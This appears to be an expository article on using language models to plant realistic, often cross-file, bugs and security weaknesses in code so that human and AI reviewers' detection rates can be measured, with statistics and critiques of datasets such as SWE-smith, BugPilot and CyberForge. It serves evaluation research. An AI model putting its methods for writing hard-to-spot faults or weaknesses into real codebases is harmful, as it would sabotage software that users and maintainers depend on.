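# Using language models to generate realistic cross-file bugs and backdoors for evaluation

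## Planting known faults to measure how well reviewers find them

Fault seeding measures how well people or tools find defects in software. An evaluator deliberately adds defects to working code, records where they are, and counts how many a reviewer reports. Software engineers adopted the method in the 1970s, mainly to judge how thorough their testing was. It has a new use now that AI models review code alongside people and language models can write defects in quantity, including some that depend on several files. Many planted defects imitate ordinary programming mistakes. Others are backdoors, code written to give someone who knows about it access or behaviour that others cannot get.

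Evaluators plant faults because nobody knows how many faults real code contains. Suppose a reviewer reads a program of 50,000 lines and reports 20 genuine defects. Whether that is a good result depends on how many there were to find. Lloyd, Yip and Chan (1999), in *Estimating the Number of Faults*, put the typical level in released software at between 1 and 10 faults per 1,000 lines. At that rate, the program contains between 50 and 500 faults, and the reviewer has found between 4% and 40% of them. In *LAVA*, which describes a system for adding security weaknesses to programs automatically, Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues argue that without code whose faults are known, neither the makers nor the users of a tool that looks for such weaknesses can measure how much it misses or how often it raises a false alarm.

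The code in such an evaluation usually comes from a repository, which holds a software project's files and the history of their changes. A seeded fault is a patch, a recorded set of line changes that turns one version of the code into another, so the evaluator can apply it, undo it and point to the exact lines. Most repositories also contain a test suite, a set of short programs that run parts of the code and check that the results are correct. When a language model writes the faults, the model with its prompts and tools is the generator. The detector is the person, model or tool that looks for the faults, and its detection rate (also called recall) is the share of seeded faults it finds.

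An evaluator also needs an oracle, a procedure that decides whether a planted change is a fault, because a change can look wrong and do no harm. The oracle is often the test suite, which exposes a fault when a test that passed before the patch fails after it. Leek (2016) explained in *Large-Scale Automated Vulnerability Addition and the Search for Truth* that every bug LAVA plants comes with an input that triggers it.

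### The error-seeding estimate

Seeding was originally meant to estimate how many faults a program still contained. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force's Rome Air Development Center, credits the idea to H. D. Mills and traces the method to wildlife censuses. A biologist can estimate how many fish live in a lake by releasing a known number of marked fish and then casting a net. The share of marked fish caught is an estimate of the share of all fish caught.

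Suppose an evaluator seeds 50 faults, and reviewers find 40 of them along with 20 native faults, which were already in the code. The reviewers found 80% of the seeded faults. If they also found 80% of the native ones, the code had 20 / 0.8 = 25 native faults, and five remain. The 1977 report estimates the total number of faults, seeded and native, as *st/c*, where *t* is the number of faults seeded, *s* is the number found of either kind, and *c* is the number of seeded faults found. In this example, the total is 60 × 50 / 40 = 75, and subtracting the 50 seeded faults leaves 25 native ones.

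The formula treats faults as balls drawn from an urn, each equally likely to be found. If there are *N* faults in total, *s* of them seeded, and *t* are found, the expected number of seeded faults among those found is *st/N*. Setting this equal to the number of seeded faults actually found and solving for *N* gives the estimate. When the counts are small, finding one more or one fewer seeded fault can change the estimate considerably. The report gives an example with 100 faults in total, 20 of them seeded, and 25 found. Finding 5 seeded faults gives the correct total of 100, but finding 6 gives 83 and finding 4 gives 125.

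The assumption of equal chances matters far more than the rounding. If reviewers have a chance *p* of finding each seeded fault and a chance *q* of finding each native one, the estimate settles near the true native total multiplied by *q/p*. Suppose they find 80% of the seeded faults but only 40% of the native ones. The 20 native finds then come from a total of about 50, so about 30 remain, but the formula gives 5. Seeded faults that are too easy make the code look cleaner than it is and overstate the reviewer's detection rate by the same factor. Realism therefore matters even to an evaluator with no interest in the native total, because the detection rate on planted faults applies to real ones only to the extent that *q* is close to *p*. Lloyd and colleagues note that estimators also perform well when the two chances differ by a known, constant ratio, but an evaluator seldom knows that ratio.

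One remedy in *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* is to sort faults by difficulty and estimate each class separately. Its worked example has 2,000 faults, of which 1,200 are easy, 600 medium and 200 hard. The debugger finds 480 easy faults, 100 medium ones and no hard ones. The method recovers the easy and medium totals but cannot estimate the hard class. Seeding faults in proportion to the true mix of difficulty avoids this problem and recovers the full 2,000 in the example, but the evaluator must know the mix beforehand.

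*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, an old study, tested the assumption on 17 Pascal programs written independently to do the same job. The researchers made 408 versions with one seeded error each and measured difficulty by the mean time before the program failed. Seeded and native errors both ranged from easy to very hard, so the two groups were roughly comparable overall. But errors of the same type were not equally hard to find, which weakens the case for sorting errors by type and treating each type as uniform. Occasionally a seeded error corrected a native one. The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) calls the necessary assumptions "troubling" but still prefers an estimate with known weaknesses to a guess, which seems about right for estimating the total number of errors. Comparing two detectors is somewhat safer, since a difference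 in difficulty between seeded and native errors doesn't change the detectors' ranking if it affects both equally, though it may not.

### How much 40 out of 50 establishes

Even with perfectly realistic faults, a detection rate from 50 of them is imprecise. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, a range computed so that, over many repetitions of the test, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true rate. For a proportion *p* observed on *n* faults, the Wilson interval, a standard choice for small samples, is

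(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

If a detector finds 40 of 50 planted faults (*p* = 0.8, *n* = 50), the confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 67% to 89%. A second detector that found 34 of 50 comparable faults would have an interval of about 54% to 79%, and those totals alone would not show with any confidence which detector is better. With 400 finds out of 500, the interval narrows to between 76% and 83%. Automatic seeding is appealing largely because experts cannot easily write 500 faults by hand.

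The total number of native faults is even less certain. The 1977 report gives an approximate method for bounding it. If reviewers find 40 of 50 seeded faults and 20 native faults, the method gives a 95% range of roughly 20 to 33 native faults in total, so between 0 and about 13 remain to be found.

These intervals account only for sampling error. The Wilson formula treats each fault as an independent trial, but 50 variations on three or four ideas in the same part of one repository provide less information than 50 independent faults would. The detection rate also ignores false alarms, so a detector that flags every line in the repository would get a perfect score. Evaluators therefore report false alarms alongside the detection rate, but native faults make false alarms hard to count, because a report that matches no seeded fault may be a mistake or a real defect that nobody knew about.

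### Mutation testing and edits by rule

Mutation testing, the most common form of seeding, measures how well a test suite detects faults. A program makes many copies of the code, each with one small change, and runs the suite on every copy. Each altered copy is called a mutant, and the suite kills it when at least one test gives a different result from the original. *Efficient Mutation Testing via Pre-Trained Language Models* (Khanfir, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2023) defines the mutation score as the share of mutants killed. Evaluations of code review often use the test suite as the oracle instead, to confirm that each change is a fault, and measure how well a reader detects the faults. Unfortunately, this excludes any fault the tests cannot catch, and those are the faults a project most needs a reader to find.

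The changes come from fixed rules called mutation operators. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, used four: replace an integer constant, swap an operator for another of the same class, negate the condition of an "if" or "while" statement, and delete a statement. Applied to a European Space Agency program of about 5,900 lines, these rules produced 11,379 mutants that compiled. Randomly assembled test suites detected the mutants about as easily as real faults, but faults that engineers had planted by hand in other programs seemed harder to detect than real ones. All the real faults came from the Space Agency program, and a result about test suites may not hold for people or models reading the code.

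Some mutants are not faults because they behave exactly as the original program does. For example, changing a comparison from "greater than or equal" to "equal" has no effect if the value can never exceed the limit. No test can kill these equivalent mutants, and no general procedure can identify all of them. *Fault-Based Testing* shows how they distort scores, using a short program that converts line endings and four mutants of it. The test suite kills one mutant, for a score of 25%, but one of the other three is equivalent, so the proper score is 33%. Another mutant survived a test that should have killed it because the original program failed in the same way. One of the chapter's authors had been using that program regularly and believed it was correct.

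Rule-based edits tend to be small and local because an operator is a pattern over a programming language's grammar, with no information about what the program is for. A large change made blindly will probably not compile, or will fail nearly every test. The number of mutants is also a constraint, since single changes alone can produce a number that grows with the square of the program's size. Two hypotheses also support using small changes. The competent programmer hypothesis holds that real programs differ from correct ones by only a little text, and the coupling effect hypothesis holds that tests able to catch simple faults will also catch complex ones. Both concern testing, so they give no similar assurance that a reader who notices a reversed comparison will also notice a mistaken assumption about what another part of the program does. Khanfir and colleagues add that many rule-made mutants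 look unnatural to developers, which is why they had a language model propose the changes.

*RepoDebug*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), is a modern example of seeding by rule. It contains faults in eight programming languages from 63 GitHub repositories. A parser turns each file into a syntax tree, a breakdown of the code into its grammatical parts. A query then collects every part of a given kind, such as all the function calls, and the program selects one at random and rewrites its text. In the paper's worked example, the query finds five calls to a function named NewType, and the program changes the name in one of them to Literal, another name in the same file. The program records the exact line and type of fault, so no one has to inspect the code to identify them. Every fault occupies a single line, apart from a class that combines two to four. A wrong import statement may affect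 other files, but the edit itself is made in one place.

This procedure offers more control, but its faults are less difficult in the ways that matter here. About 53% are syntax errors such as a missing bracket or comma, and only about 6% are logic errors. When Liu and colleagues ran the altered code, only about 5% of the faults compiled without an immediate failure. *Fault-Based Testing* treats a mutant that the compiler rejects as invalid, so much of the set would not count by that standard. A low score on the set is therefore hard to interpret. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model and the strongest overall of the ten in the study, gave the right line for 11% of the syntax errors and 7% of the logic errors, but a developer would leave most syntax errors to the compiler.

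The detection rate also depends heavily on what counts as a find. The same model named at least one faulty line in 24.8% of the instances with several faults, and located all the faults in 0.11% of them.

### Seeding for evaluation and seeding for training

The same planted faults can test a detector or train one. Researchers built many of the recent model-based generators for training, because a model learning to repair code needs a very large supply of broken code and an automatic way to check that a repair worked. Evaluators also use these generators, but testing has different requirements. In training, some mislabelled or near-duplicate examples among many thousands do limited harm, and an unnatural mix of faults may not matter if the model still improves. In a test with 50 faults, each wrong label changes the detection rate by two percentage points, and the mix of faults largely determines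 what the rate measures.

An evaluation also depends on the detector not having seen the answers. *RepoDebug* uses 46 repositories for training and 17 for testing. It draws only on repositories created after the start of 2022, to reduce the chance that models had already seen the code. Splitting by repository prevents the same files from appearing in both sets, but both sets contain the same 22 fault types, so a model trained on the 46 repositories has also learned what sort of edit to look for in the 17. Liu and colleagues checked for prior exposure by comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on instances from before and after April 2024. Exact repairs fell from 11.3% to 8.3%, which they take as a possible sign of leakage, although the model's rate of naming the correct fault type rose slightly, from 41.9% to 43.2%.

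## What makes a fault span several files

Each fault in *RepoDebug* comes from an edit at one place in one file, and a reviewer can find most of them without opening another file. Language models can also write faults that involve several files. But people use "cross-file" for at least three properties, and a fault may have only one of them.

For example, suppose an online shop has a function in parcel.py called weight() that returns a parcel's weight in kilograms. Another file, postage.py, multiplies the result by £2 per kilogram, so posting a 3 kg parcel costs £6. If a developer changes weight() to return grams but doesn't update postage.py, posting the same parcel costs £6,000.

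### Edited files, distant symptoms and what a reader must see

The simplest meaning of "cross-file" is that the patch edits several files. The postage fault does not meet this definition, because its patch changes only parcel.py. Datasets often report the number of edited files because a program can count them from the patch, but this measure includes some faults that can be found within a single file and misses others that span several. A patch that puts one spelling mistake in each of two files edits both, yet a reader can spot either mistake alone. The postage fault switches parcel.py to grams but leaves postage.py unchanged, whereas a correct switch would edit both files and change the price in postage.py to £0.002 per gram.

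"Cross-file" can also mean that the cause lies in one file and the symptom in another, as in the postage example. *On the Effectiveness of Function-Level Vulnerability Detectors for Inter-Procedural Vulnerabilities* (2024) defines this kind exactly for security weaknesses, using functions instead of files. A weakness is inter-procedural if the fix changes a statement in one function, the weakness takes effect at a statement in another, and the second statement depends on the first through the data it uses or the path the program takes. Each different function along that route counts as a layer, so the postage fault has two layers, weight() and the function that works out the price. Since two functions often share a file, a count of inter-procedural weaknesses will overstate the number that cross files.

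This second meaning creates a scoring problem, because the location of the cause is partly a convention. A developer could repair the shop's code by restoring kilograms in parcel.py or by dividing by 1,000 in postage.py. The evaluator's record lists parcel.py as the location, but a reviewer who reports that postage.py treats grams as kilograms has also found the fault. A scorer that only compares line numbers with the patch would count that report as both a miss and a false alarm.

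The third meaning is that a reader has to see several files to recognise the fault. A function that returns grams is reasonable by itself, and so is code that multiplies a weight by a price, so only someone who knows about both can tell that they disagree. This property depends on the surrounding text as well as on what the code does. If a comment above weight() still gives the unit as kilograms, the contradiction is visible in parcel.py alone, although the symptom is as far away as before. No program can measure this property directly. An evaluator can show a strong reader each file by itself and drop any fault the reader recognises, but the reader may miss some faults that are visible in a single file.

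For measuring review, the useful definition of a cross-file fault is a fault that people can recognise only by considering two or more files together, or that occurs only when the contents of those files are combined. The postage fault meets the first condition. Changes that are harmless separately but fail in combination meet the second, and tests can check for those automatically.

### Restoring one file at a time

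Self-play SWE-RL (SSR) is a training method in which one language model plants bugs in a repository and also learns to repair them. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, describe several automatic checks on each planted bug. The patch must change a minimum number of files and make a minimum number of passing tests fail. It must also pass a check they call inverse mutation testing, which works as follows:

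1. Apply the whole patch, run the tests and record which ones fail.
2. Restore one of the changed files to its original version and leave the other changes in place.
3. Run the tests again. If at least one of the recorded failures now passes, that file contributes to the bug.
4. Return to the fully buggy state and repeat for the next file. If restoring some file cures no test, reject the patch.

This procedure uses the tests to judge the changes, the reverse of ordinary mutation testing. Let *F*(*S*) be the set of tests that fail when only the changes to the files in *S* are present, and let *A* be all the changed files. The check requires that, for every file *i* in *A*, some test in *F*(*A*) is missing from *F*(*A* without *i*).

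Wei and colleagues say this verifies that "each file in the bug-injection patch is necessary to trigger the bug". That is true if the patch contains a single bug, but the check does not establish that it does. Four small variations on the shop show where the check succeeds and fails. These cases are not from Wei and colleagues, and their verdicts come from applying the published rule by hand.

Suppose first that a patch makes weight() in parcel.py return grams and also makes labels.py swap the day and month on address labels. A postage test and a label test both fail. Restoring parcel.py fixes the first, and restoring labels.py fixes the second. The patch therefore passes the check, even though it contains two independent faults that a reviewer could find separately. This probably matters in practice, because one of SSR's main strategies is to delete code from several files, and deletions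 in different files can easily break different tests. It does little harm in training, where the model still has to repair all the damage, but in an evaluation the patch would wrongly count as a single cross-file fault.

Now suppose that weight() can return either unit, with kilograms as the default, and that postage.py explicitly requests kilograms. The patch changes the default to grams in parcel.py and removes the explicit request from postage.py. Either change alone leaves the price at £6, but together they produce £6,000. Restoring either file makes the test pass, so the patch counts as a cross-file fault, correctly this time, because the bug requires both changes.

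In the third case, weight() in parcel.py returns grams instead of kilograms, and postage.py charges £3 per kilogram instead of £2. The only relevant test expects £6 for a 3 kg parcel. With both changes the code gives £9,000. Restoring parcel.py gives £9 and restoring postage.py gives £6,000, so the test fails either way and the check rejects the patch, even though both files are at fault. The result depends on whether the tests cover each part of the program separately. If the suite also tested weight() alone and the price per kilogram alone, restoring either file would make one of those tests pass, and the check would accept the patch.

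The last case is the original postage fault, in which only parcel.py changes. Restoring that file restores the whole program, so the patch passes automatically. But any rule requiring at least two changed files excludes this fault. Such a rule is meant to filter out trivial one-line changes, which Wei and colleagues found a plain request for bugs tended to produce. It also removes the kind of fault that most clearly requires a reader to connect two files.

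A complementary check would apply each file's change alone to clean code and require every test to pass. The independent faults in the first case would fail this check, because each change breaks a test by itself.

| Patch | Restore one file at a time | Apply each change alone | Fails only in combination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent faults | Accepted | Each breaks a test | No |
| Two changes that fail only together | Accepted | Neither breaks a test | Yes |
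| Two changes that each break the same test | Rejected | Each breaks the test | No |
| One edit that breaks another file's assumption | Accepted, but excluded by the minimum file count | The edit breaks a test | No, though a reader needs both files |

For a two-file patch, the complementary check needs no extra test runs, because restoring one file in the buggy program gives the same code as applying the other file's change alone to clean code. The checks differ only in that SSR's requires at least one failing test to pass after the file is restored, while the complementary check requires that no tests fail.

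When a patch changes more than two files, each check catches patches that the other misses. If two changes cause the failure and a third does nothing, none of the three breaks a test alone, but SSR's check rejects the patch because restoring the third file fixes no test. A four-file patch can pass both checks and still contain two separate two-file faults. An evaluator can exclude it by requiring that the same test pass again whichever file is restored, using results that SSR's procedure already produces. All of these checks assume reliable tests, since a test that passes or fails at random can make a change that does nothing seem to contribute to the failure.

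The one-file postage fault still doesn't qualify, so it needs a separate category. An evaluator can include it by recording both where the edit was made and where the symptom appears, and by checking that the fault can't be identified from either file alone.

### How many files the patches change

The number of edited files is still the figure datasets provide most often. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) compares five collections of Python bugs. SWE-bench Verified contains real, human-checked issues, and R2E-Gym undoes developers' changes. The other three are synthetic. SWE-smith perturbs existing code, BugInstruct asks a model to plant bugs, and FeatAdd asks a model to add a feature and keeps the result if it accidentally breaks a test.

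| Collection | Origin of the fault | Bugs compared | Average files changed | Average patch length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Real issues | 500 | 1.2 | 394 |
| R2E-Gym | Developers' changes, undone | 1,000 | 2.6 | 353 |
| SWE-smith | Rules and model rewrites | 1,000 | 1.2 | 598 |
| BugInstruct | Model, on purpose | 1,000 | 1.3 | 435 |
| FeatAdd | Model, by accident | 785 | 4.2 | 4,376 |

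The figure of 4.2 for FeatAdd counts the files in the whole feature, so it doesn't show that the fault itself spans several files. The average patch is about eleven times as long as in SWE-bench Verified, measured in tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), and it adds a net 416 lines. The mistake that breaks the test might be in only one of those lines. Restoring the files one at a time could help locate it, although removing part of a feature may also break the rest. R2E-Gym has a milder version of the same problem, since a developer's change may include work unrelated to the fault.

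For BugInstruct, Sonwane and colleagues told the model to separate the root cause from the place where the error appears, and allowed it to edit several interacting files. It changed only 1.3 files on average. The model may still have followed the instructions, since a single edit can cause an error far away, as the postage fault does, but the file count doesn't measure how often that happened.

*CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plants security weaknesses in C and C++ projects with even more concentrated edits. It reports that 1,025 of the 1,034 validated weaknesses were planted by changing one file, and none by changing more than three. One of the system's two pipelines, which supplied 643 of the weaknesses, requires a single-file edit. This requirement explains only part of the result, because at most nine of the other pipeline's 391 weaknesses (2.3%)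 involved more than one file.

Lbath and colleagues also compared the planted edits with 300 real security patches. They measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, here the share of patches that change at most a given number of files. The gap was 0.123, compared with 0.065 between two collections of real patches. Since 99% of the planted edits changed one file, this implies that about 87% of the real patches did. Lbath and colleagues conclude that the planted edits broadly resemble real ones, but on this measure noticeably too few of them change more than one file.

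### Scattered fixes in HUNK4J

Real bugs better show how far a fix can spread. *Characterizing Multi-Hunk Patches* (Nashid, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) examined all 835 bugs in Defects4J, a collection of reproducible bugs from Java projects. The fixes for 372 bugs (44.6%) had at least two hunks, which are separate blocks of consecutive edits, and these bugs form the paper's dataset, HUNK4J. Only 128 of the 372 fixes changed more than one file. Across all 372, the average was 1.59 files and the median was one. The maximum was 16, for a fix that altered how one project handled errors.

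Those 128 bugs are about 15% of Defects4J. The share for security patches in Lbath and colleagues' comparison works out to about 13%, and Sonwane and colleagues put 40 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified bugs, or 8%, in a multi-file subset. Roughly one fix in ten therefore seems to edit several files, at least in collections of this kind. The share of faults that require a reader to see several files may be different, because this count leaves out faults like the postage error, which one edit can repair, and includes fixes that repeat an obvious correction in many places.

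HUNK4J has two measures of dispersion. The first, hunk divergence, begins by scoring the difference between two hunks:

*D* = *L* × (*T* + *γP*) / (1 + *γ*)

*L* ranges from 0 for identical wording to 1 for wording with nothing in common. *T* is the distance between the hunks in the file's syntax tree, scaled between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 if they are in different files. *P* is 0 for hunks in the same file, and otherwise 1 minus the fraction of the longer file path taken up by the prefix the two paths share. The weight *γ* is 2 for hunks in different files. The score for a patch of *n* hunks is ln(*n*) times the average *D* over all pairs of hunks.

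For two hunks in different files with *L* = 0.9 and *P* = 0.25, *D* is 0.9 × 1.5 / 3 = 0.45, and the patch scores 0.69 × 0.45 = 0.31. Four hunks with the same average difference would score 0.62. The median in HUNK4J is 0.42 and the highest score is 1.60. Because *L* multiplies the other terms, a patch that makes the same edit in five distant files scores zero. Hunk divergence measures how varied and scattered the edits are, not whether a fault depends on all of them.

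The second measure, spatial proximity, sorts patches into five classes by location. In the table, a package is a named group of related Java files. The last column gives the share of bugs that o4-mini, the strongest of the six models in the study, repaired on its first attempt.

| Class | Where the hunks are | Bugs | Mean divergence | Repaired by o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus | One method | 59 | 0.25 | 49% |
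| Cluster | One file, different methods | 185 | 0.43 | 24% |
| Orbit | Different files, one package | 67 | 0.56 | 24% |
| Sprawl | Different packages, nearby directories | 50 | 0.67 | 22% |
| Fragment | Different packages, distant directories | 11 | 0.74 | 0% |

No model repaired any of the eleven Fragment bugs without extra help, but eleven bugs are too few to establish the hard boundary that Nashid and colleagues describe. The 95% Wilson interval for 0 out of 11 reaches 26%, which is above o4-mini's rate for the Sprawl class. When the researchers gave o4-mini similar past fixes and let it retry after errors, it repaired three of the eleven. The clearest drop in repair rate is between Nucleus and Cluster, both of which lie within one file, and moving from one file to several made almost no further difference. However, every model received the exact location of the bug, so the study measures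 how well models coordinate repairs and provides little evidence about whether they would have found the places to repair.

Newer systems do far better. *Beyond Accuracy* (Nashid, Ding et al., 2025) tested four coding agents, which can search a repository and run its tests, on 404 multi-hunk bugs in Java and Python. The agents repaired between 27% and 93% of the bugs, though success still fell as the edits became more scattered. The results also cast doubt on file counts as a measure of what a fault involves. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, passed the tests for 92.8% of the bugs, but no agent edited every file in the developers' fix for more than 75.3% of them. Claude Code therefore passed the tests for at least 17.5% of the bugs without editing every file the developers had changed. Either the tests missed part of the fault or the original fix touched more files than the repair needed.

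### Reviewing code in parts

The distinction between these kinds of fault matters when nobody reads the whole program. A team may assign different directories to different people, and an evaluator may split a repository that is too large for a model's input. If one reviewer gets parcel.py and another gets postage.py, both can review their own file perfectly and still miss the fault.

If a repository's *n* files are split at random among reviewers who each read *m* of them, the chance that one reviewer gets both files of a two-file fault is (*m* − 1)/(*n* − 1). With 100 files split evenly among ten reviewers, this is 9/99, or about 9%, so no reviewer would see both files for about 91% of two-file faults. For a three-file fault, the chance that one reviewer gets all three files is below 1%.

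Sensible splits do better than random ones because related files tend to be close together. In HUNK4J, 67 of the 128 multi-file fixes stayed within one package, so a review divided by package would have kept about half of them whole. Reviewing every pair of parts would cover every two-file fault but require much more reading. If 100 files were split into ten equal parts, there would be 45 pairs of 20 files each, or 900 file readings instead of 100. Giving each reviewer a summary of what the functions in other parts expect and return would take less reading, but it would work for the postage fault only if the summary included units.

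Whole-code review has its own disadvantage, since a reader with more material may pay less attention to each piece. An evaluator can compare it with review in parts by running both on the same seeded faults. Suppose there are 50 cross-file faults. Both methods find 18 of them, whole-code review alone finds another 12, review in parts alone finds another 4, and neither finds the remaining 16. The detection rates are then 60% for whole-code review and 44% for review in parts.

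The 34 faults on which the methods agree carry no information about which is better, so the exact McNemar test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the other 16. If the methods were equally good, each of those 16 would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction, is

2 × (1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820) / 2¹⁶ ≈ 0.08.

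The terms in brackets count the ways to get 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 heads in 16 tosses. A gap of 16 percentage points is large, but a value of 0.08 is only suggestive, because equally good methods would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in thirteen. With 75 faults in the same proportions, the split would be 18 to 6 and the value would fall to about 0.02. Like the intervals for detection rates, this calculation assumes that the faults are independent.

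Both methods in the comparison should also have the same total reading time or computing budget and raise a similar number of false alarms. If the detector is a model, the evaluator should run each method more than once, because a model may find a fault on one run and miss it on the next, and some of the 16 disagreements could be due to this variation alone. The evaluator should also repeat the comparison on seeded faults that a reader can recognise from a single file. If whole-code review does better by a similar margin on those faults, its advantage has little to do with seeing both halves of a fault.

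## Asking a model to write faults, on purpose or by accident

An evaluator can ask a language model to write a fault, or ask it for working code and keep the attempts that break something. Faults from the second method are accidental, like most that people write, and some researchers argue that this makes them more realistic.

### Rewriting one function at a time

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, used both approaches to build a set of 50,137 faults in 128 Python repositories. They first had an agent install each project, then checked its instructions by hand and confirmed that more than 80% of the tests passed. The rest of the procedure is automatic:

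1. A program lists the functions and classes in the code, leaving out the tests.
2. A model, usually OpenAI's o3-mini, writes a new version of one of them. Under the "modify" strategy, the model sees the original and a request for a logical error, with three suggestions drawn at random from a list of nine. Under the "rewrite" strategy, it sees the file with one function's body removed and a request to implement that function from its name, inputs and description.
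3. The program runs the tests on the altered code and keeps the change if at least one test that used to pass now fails. It discards changes that make the tests run for more than two minutes.

The set also includes rule-based edits, combinations of smaller faults, and "mirrored" pull requests, in which a model undoes a past change to the project. In the table below, the yield is the share of candidates that broke a test. The difficulty score comes from a model that Yang and colleagues trained on people's estimates of repair time. The model rates a task 1 if the repair should take under 15 minutes, 5 if it should take up to an hour, and 9 if it should take longer. Real tasks from SWE-bench average 5.0.

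| Strategy | Candidates | Kept | Yield | Median lines changed | Mean difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify (error requested) | 31,950 | 17,887 | 56% | 3 | 3.3 |
| Rewrite (working code requested) | 11,908 | 4,173 | 35% | 24 | 5.3 |
| Mirrored pull request | 6,934 | 2,344 | 34% | 14 | 4.9 |
| Rule-based edit | 38,866 | 15,641 | 40% | 5 | 3.6 |
| Combination | 10,416 | 10,092 | 97% | 11 | 5.7 |

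Yang and colleagues report the yield for mirrored pull requests as 13% in their text and 34% in their table, and their counts support the 34% figure.

The 35% yield for rewriting does not measure how often o3-mini writes wrong code, because the discarded 65% includes wrong functions that no test covers as well as correct ones. Some of the remaining faults are functions that do what the description asks but differ from the original in a way the description leaves open. In the online shop, if the description of weight() specifies only that it returns a parcel's weight, a model that writes it to return grams has followed its instructions, but the function would still break postage.py, which the model was not given. Rewriting may therefore produce some cross-file faults without anyone asking for them, although Yang and colleagues did not count these.

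Both strategies are cheap. A candidate fault costs about 0.4 cents with the modify strategy and 3.9 cents with the rewrite strategy, or roughly 0.7 and 11 cents for each fault kept. For Flask, a Python web framework, the modify strategy produced 267 usable faults in 23 minutes for $2.47. Yang and colleagues estimate that the 11 Flask tasks in SWE-bench, which come from real issues, took 38 hours of human work.

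The modified functions were easier to repair. Yang and colleagues found that most of their faults were simple assignment mistakes, such as swapping the values of two variables, even though the prompt suggested many kinds of error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, repaired 507 of 1,000 rewritten functions. For modified functions, the count is 802 of 1,000 in one table and 605 in another. Accidental faults were harder to repair by either count, but they also changed eight times as many lines.

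Mirroring has a model undo a real past change to a codebase. Reversing the old patch directly usually fails because later edits have moved the lines, so the model has to find the equivalent code and undo the change there. To check the method, Yang and colleagues tried to recreate 100 SWE-bench tasks from Django, a web framework. They recovered 92, of which 84 broke exactly the same tests as the originals. However, undoing a change does not always introduce a bug, because if the change added a feature, the program may have worked well without it.

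### Combining single faults

Modifying or rewriting a function changes only one file. To get faults that span several files, Yang and colleagues merged patches that had already broken a test. A program takes two to four faults from the same file, or two to five from the same directory, applies them one after another, and runs the tests again. The directory version keeps only combinations that change at least two files, and it produced 4,227 instances. Yang and colleagues grouped faults by directory because 75% of the SWE-bench tasks that edit several files stay within a single directory.

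The program does not check whether the faults interact. They are very unlikely to depend on each other, because the program merges only faults that each broke a test alone. These combinations are therefore like the patch that changes parcel weights to grams and also swaps the day and month on address labels. The 97% yield is also unsurprising, because patches that each break a test alone will nearly always break one together.

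Each fault in a combination can be a cross-file fault if recognising it takes knowledge of another file, but combining it with others doesn't make it more of one. An evaluator of code review should record the combination as several seeded faults and score each separately. Otherwise, the scorer has to credit a reviewer who finds one of two faults with both or neither.

*SWE-Hub* (2026) describes a more promising approach, in which an agent looks for dependencies between components before editing the code. The agent picks code that the tests exercise and that connects to other components, for example through function calls, shared data or configuration. It then rewrites a block of that code and looks for failures elsewhere in the system.

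Yang and colleagues built their dataset for training and state that it is not suitable for evaluation as it stands. The failing tests remain in the repository, where an agent can run them, and nobody checked whether the model-written bug reports were vague or gave away the answer. A test of code review would not need the reports, but it would have to remove the failing tests, because a detector that can run them hardly needs to read the code. Yang and colleagues add that synthetic faults would have to be thoroughly compared with real ones to be used for evaluation.

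### Telling an agent to break code or to extend it

BugPilot, Sonwane and colleagues' system, works in the same 128 repositories but gives the model more freedom. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, can read and edit any file and run commands. For BugInstruct, the researchers told it to plant a fault that breaks an existing test and that a reader could not reliably find from the code alone. For FeatAdd, they told it to choose a new feature and build it without breaking anything. In both cases, they then ran the tests and kept the agent's work if any test failed. A model then wrote a bug report from the output of the failing tests.

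FeatAdd's patches are by far the longest, but about half of their lines are documentation and about half of their files are new. The table shows average patch lengths and three models' repair success rates, with R2E-Gym for comparison.

| Collection | Lines of code | Lines of documentation | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | – | – | 63.5% | 68.7% | 32.8% |
| SWE-smith | 8.8 | 4.0 | 65.9% | 77.5% | 29.4% |
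| BugInstruct | 14.5 | 5.8 | 54.6% | 67.8% | 13.4% |
| FeatAdd | 206.5 | 233.0 | 41.4% | 53.4% | 18.5% |

FeatAdd was the most difficult collection for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, but GPT-4o, the weakest of the three models, repaired fewer of the BugInstruct faults. Sonwane and colleagues nonetheless call FeatAdd the most difficult for all three. If GPT-4o tried every bug at least once, its five-point gap between the two collections is about three standard errors, so chance probably doesn't explain it. Perhaps BugInstruct faults take more skill to trace, while FeatAdd faults mostly take more searching and include some with trivial repairs.

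These rates measure repair, not detection. The repairing agent starts with a bug report, so it knows that the code contains a fault and roughly what goes wrong, whereas a reviewer has to notice the fault first. The collections could easily rank differently on the two tasks. A reversed condition in a long file may escape most readers but take seconds to repair once someone reports the symptom, while a new feature that visibly conflicts with the rest of the program may be easy to notice but slow to fix.

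Agents that search for bugs unprompted also find different kinds from those that maintainers repair. *PROBE* (2026) sorted both sets into 33 types. Wrong arithmetic or comparison expressions made up 18.5% of the bugs that agents found but only 9.9% of those that people found. People were more likely to find and fix failures visible to anyone running the code. BugInstruct and FeatAdd keep only faults that make a test fail, so they probably lean towards observable failures too. *Active-SWE* (2026) is closer to the reviewer's position because it asks agents to fix bugs without any report. It counts a further bug as revealed only if a test reproduces it.

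### Whether accidental faults are more realistic

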